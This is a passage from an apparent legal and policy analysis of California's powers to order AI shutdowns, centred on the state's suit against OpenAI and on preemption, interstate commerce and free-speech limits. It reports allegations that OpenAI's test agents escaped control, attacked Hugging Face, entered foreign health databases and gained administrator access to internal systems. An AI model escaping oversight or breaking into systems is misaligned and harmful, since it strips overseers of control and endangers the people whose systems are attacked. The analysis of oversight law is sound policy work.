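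Governments can also demand safety measures in their contracts. California, for example, could refuse to buy AI services from a developer that hasn't passed a shutdown drill. This would affect only companies that want the state's business, but it would be easier to defend in court than a general rule because a state has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator.

### California's suit against OpenAI

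California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, without any shutdown law to rely on. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that the attack lasted about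 two and a half days and involved about 700 agents.

A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases holding health information and, in a separate attack, gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though that figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

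California is seeking civil penalties, the surrender of profits, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and a court order. The order would require OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The penalties depend almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents instead, the total would be $3.5 million. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. They came to about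 $302 million because the company had distributed misleading material so many times.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The fact that competitors have the same problem is a weak legal defense, but it is a better argument for a statute, because a court order against OpenAI would not make any other developer improve its tests.

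The fraud claim is fairly conventional, since courts often compare what a company promised with what it did. The nuisance claim is riskier. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, so nuisance law can cover a dangerous product as well as a polluted site. But a California trial judge rejected a similar theory against opioid manufacturers in 2021. OpenAI can also argue that one break-in did not harm a considerable number of Californians.

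As of early December, no court had ruled on the allegations. The lead paint case took from 2000 to 2019 to reach a settlement. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but the state first has to know what is happening. Bonta announced an investigation in August, served a subpoena in late September and sued 18 weeks after the attack ended. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

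A coalition of attorneys general from other states asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. None of these attorneys general had the power to order an immediate halt either.

General laws therefore seem adequate for punishing a developer after an attack and perhaps for changing its practices. They also apply to incidents that SB 53's reporting rules miss, but they are a poor way to stop an attack that lasts less than three days. No state standard defines a secure test environment, so if Bonta wins, a judge will have to decide what counts as one.

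### Whether the state has the people to do it

The complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the new laws. Without such specialists, a lawyer reading a company's answer to a subpoena may not notice that a set of agent logs is missing.

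The Office of Emergency Services has the most urgent staffing problem. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one AI specialist on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about six allowing for vacations and training. Keeping two on duty takes about twelve. The office has long experience with fires and earthquakes, but it would need AI specialists to judge a developer's claim that an alarm is false.

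The Government Operations Agency already has to set up the verifier and auditor systems, and the November proposals would add to its work. Wiblin urges the legislature to fund this work in the coming budget, and notes that hiring takes time.

A modest team would cost little relative to the size of the industry. If the state hired 40 specialists across the three offices at $350,000 each, including benefits and equipment, it would spend $14 million a year. A levy of about $2.3 million on each of six large developers would cover this. Recruiting would be harder than raising the money, because these specialists could earn much more at the companies they would be regulating.

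The state's finances also depend on those companies. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an August report which found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A governor considering a long shutdown would know that it could hurt the state budget. Bonta's suit shows that the state is still willing to confront one of these companies. Even so, a levy reserved for the regulators would protect them better than annual funding that lawmakers could cut.

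### Preemption and the December 2025 order

Congress can override state AI laws if it acts within its constitutional powers, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened some broadband funding for states with such laws. It asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override many state rules. In *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, California Governor Gavin Newsom said the order would protect "grift and corruption" and threaten state laws that protect children and seniors.

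The best argument for federal control is that a frontier model is a national product with national security implications. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and federal officials have intelligence about foreign threats that California officials lack. California's best answer is that states have traditionally protected public safety, and Congress has not passed a law removing their authority to do so here. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but a policy that Congress has not enacted cannot preempt it.

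Existing federal statutes can still override particular state laws. In August 2025, a federal judge ruled that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, blocked a California law requiring large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes. This argument is weaker against SB 53 because that law concerns developers' own safety practices, not what people post.

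Congress has declined to override state AI laws at least twice. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them failed in July 2025. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defense bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* from the California Attorney General's Office. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

The next Congress will probably be even less willing to override state AI laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Even if every Republican voted to override state laws, supporters would need 16 Democrats to reach the 60 Senate votes that most bills require, and about 45 in the House. A strong federal safety law could face a presidential veto, and Wiblin notes that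 overcoming one takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats could still accept some preemption in return for federal rules the president would sign.

Federal contracts can also limit California's power. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If lawmakers copied this clause into a shutdown law, a contract requiring uninterrupted service could partly exempt a model from the state's orders. Even without the clause, California would have trouble cutting off a model the military was using, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations. The simplest solution is to let state officials stop other uses of the model and leave decisions about federal uses to the federal government.

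### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long held that this limits state laws even when Congress has not acted. A state may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state ones. Courts may also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit.

In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very tight spaces. The ban applies wherever the farm is, and most of the pork sold in California comes from other states. The Court rejected the producers' argument that a law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. But six of the nine justices left courts able to compare a law's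 burdens and benefits in future cases.

Developers' strongest argument is that they can't train the same model under two sets of rules, whereas a farmer can keep separate pigs for California. A shutdown order would also cut off users in every state, though only about 12% of Americans live in California. Defenders of the law can answer that it treats companies from all states alike and that many of the companies it affects most are Californian, so it hardly protects local business. They can also argue that its benefits are unusually large because it is meant to prevent catastrophes.

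California seems likely to win this argument over reporting and independent checks, which cost little compared with training a model. The shutdown power is more vulnerable, though the state could reduce the burden on other states by limiting an order to the dangerous agents and moving customers to a safe earlier version. No court appears to have decided how *Ross* applies to a frontier AI safety law.

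### Companies and data centers outside California

A related objection is that California may have no authority over some developers. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not require any connection to the state, so read literally, it would cover a company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it to a Californian. New York's law avoids this problem by covering only models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

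In *Ross*, the Supreme Court considered a rule about goods sold inside California. It distinguished an older case in which Illinois had tried to control transactions between people with no connection to the state. An out-of-state developer would argue that a training run in another state is closer to the Illinois case. California would reply that an escaped AI agent can attack a Los Angeles hospital from anywhere, and that states have always been able to protect people within their borders from harm that starts outside them.

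The objection is weak for companies based in California, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, because a court can order a company under its authority to stop machines it controls in another state. Wiblin also expects California to be able to apply its rules, within limits, to companies that only do business there. But if a developer refused to act, California officials could not shut down a cloud company's servers in Virginia without that company's cooperation or help from Virginia's courts.

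The legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring a connection to California, such as offices, customers or an imminent threat to people in the state. It should also address orders to companies rather than buildings. Courts have not yet settled how far a state's authority extends under an AI safety law.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. Courts are more tolerant when a state requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services. SB 53 relies heavily on required disclosures, so companies could challenge much of the law at once by arguing that these disclosures go beyond plain facts.

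Challengers could cite two useful 2024 precedents from the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that companies assess whether their services exposed children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the danger. The *NetChoice* reports went only to the state, so keeping a document confidential does not necessarily protect a reporting requirement from such a ruling.

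A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish opinions on a disputed subject, the chance that its products will cause a catastrophe. The state's reply is that both earlier laws concerned companies' views about other people's speech. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it tests its own product, protects its weights and responds to accidents, which is closer to what regulators require of a drug maker. That distinction seems persuasive, especially for incident reports, because a description of how 300 agents entered a server is factual. An assessment of whether a model could help end civilization is more open to dispute.

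Courts have tested free speech objections to AI laws more than most others. In 2025, a federal judge struck down another California law on election deepfakes because it restricted protected speech. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, but in March 2026 a judge refused to block it while the case continued. The xAI case is more relevant to SB 53 because it concerns disclosures about how a developer builds its models. Neither decision settles whether the state can require a company to write and publish a catastrophic risk framework.

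A company might also argue that shutting down a chatbot restricts speech. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death. California would be in a stronger position if it ordered a shutdown because AI agents were breaking into computers than if it did so because it objected to the content of a model's output. A due process challenge would depend more on how quickly the developer could get a hearing after an emergency order.

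SB 53 is severable, so if a court strikes down one provision, the others can remain in force. The legislature should make the new bills severable too, because incident reports and independent testing would still be useful if a court rejected the shutdown power.

### Whether states should act at all

The White House wants fewer restrictions on AI development, partly because of competition from China, and argues that conflicting state laws hold companies back. Company leaders endorsed self-regulation over government oversight when they met Trump in September to sign the White House accord, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. But the companies have not rejected outside supervision altogether. Wiblin notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for evaluators inside every frontier company, and OpenAI responded to Bonta's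 suit by offering to help develop standards for the whole industry.

Newsom compares leaving safety to the companies with letting a fox guard a henhouse. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that he wants Congress to adopt California's plan or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A floor would set a national minimum for every developer and let states require more. A company that wants one set of rules would prefer a ceiling, which would prevent states from going further.

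A valid democratic objection to state action is that people in Ohio use the same models as people in California but have no vote for the governor who might shut one down. But people in Ohio would also suffer from a catastrophe that California could have prevented. Congress cannot pass strong rules over a veto, and the president is relying on an accord without penalties, so the practical alternative to state regulation for the next two years may be no binding safety rules.

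The case for state action is strongest for incident reports and independent testing, because several states can use the same report or evaluation. Shutdown orders, however, can conflict. If California ordered a developer to stop a model while another state ordered it to keep the model running for hospitals, the company could not fully obey both. A national authority could weigh the effects across states, so federal law is the better place for this power in the long run. Until Congress creates such an authority, California could consult other states before cutting off their hospitals and utilities, and write its law so that a prompt federal order dealing with the same danger would replace the state's order.
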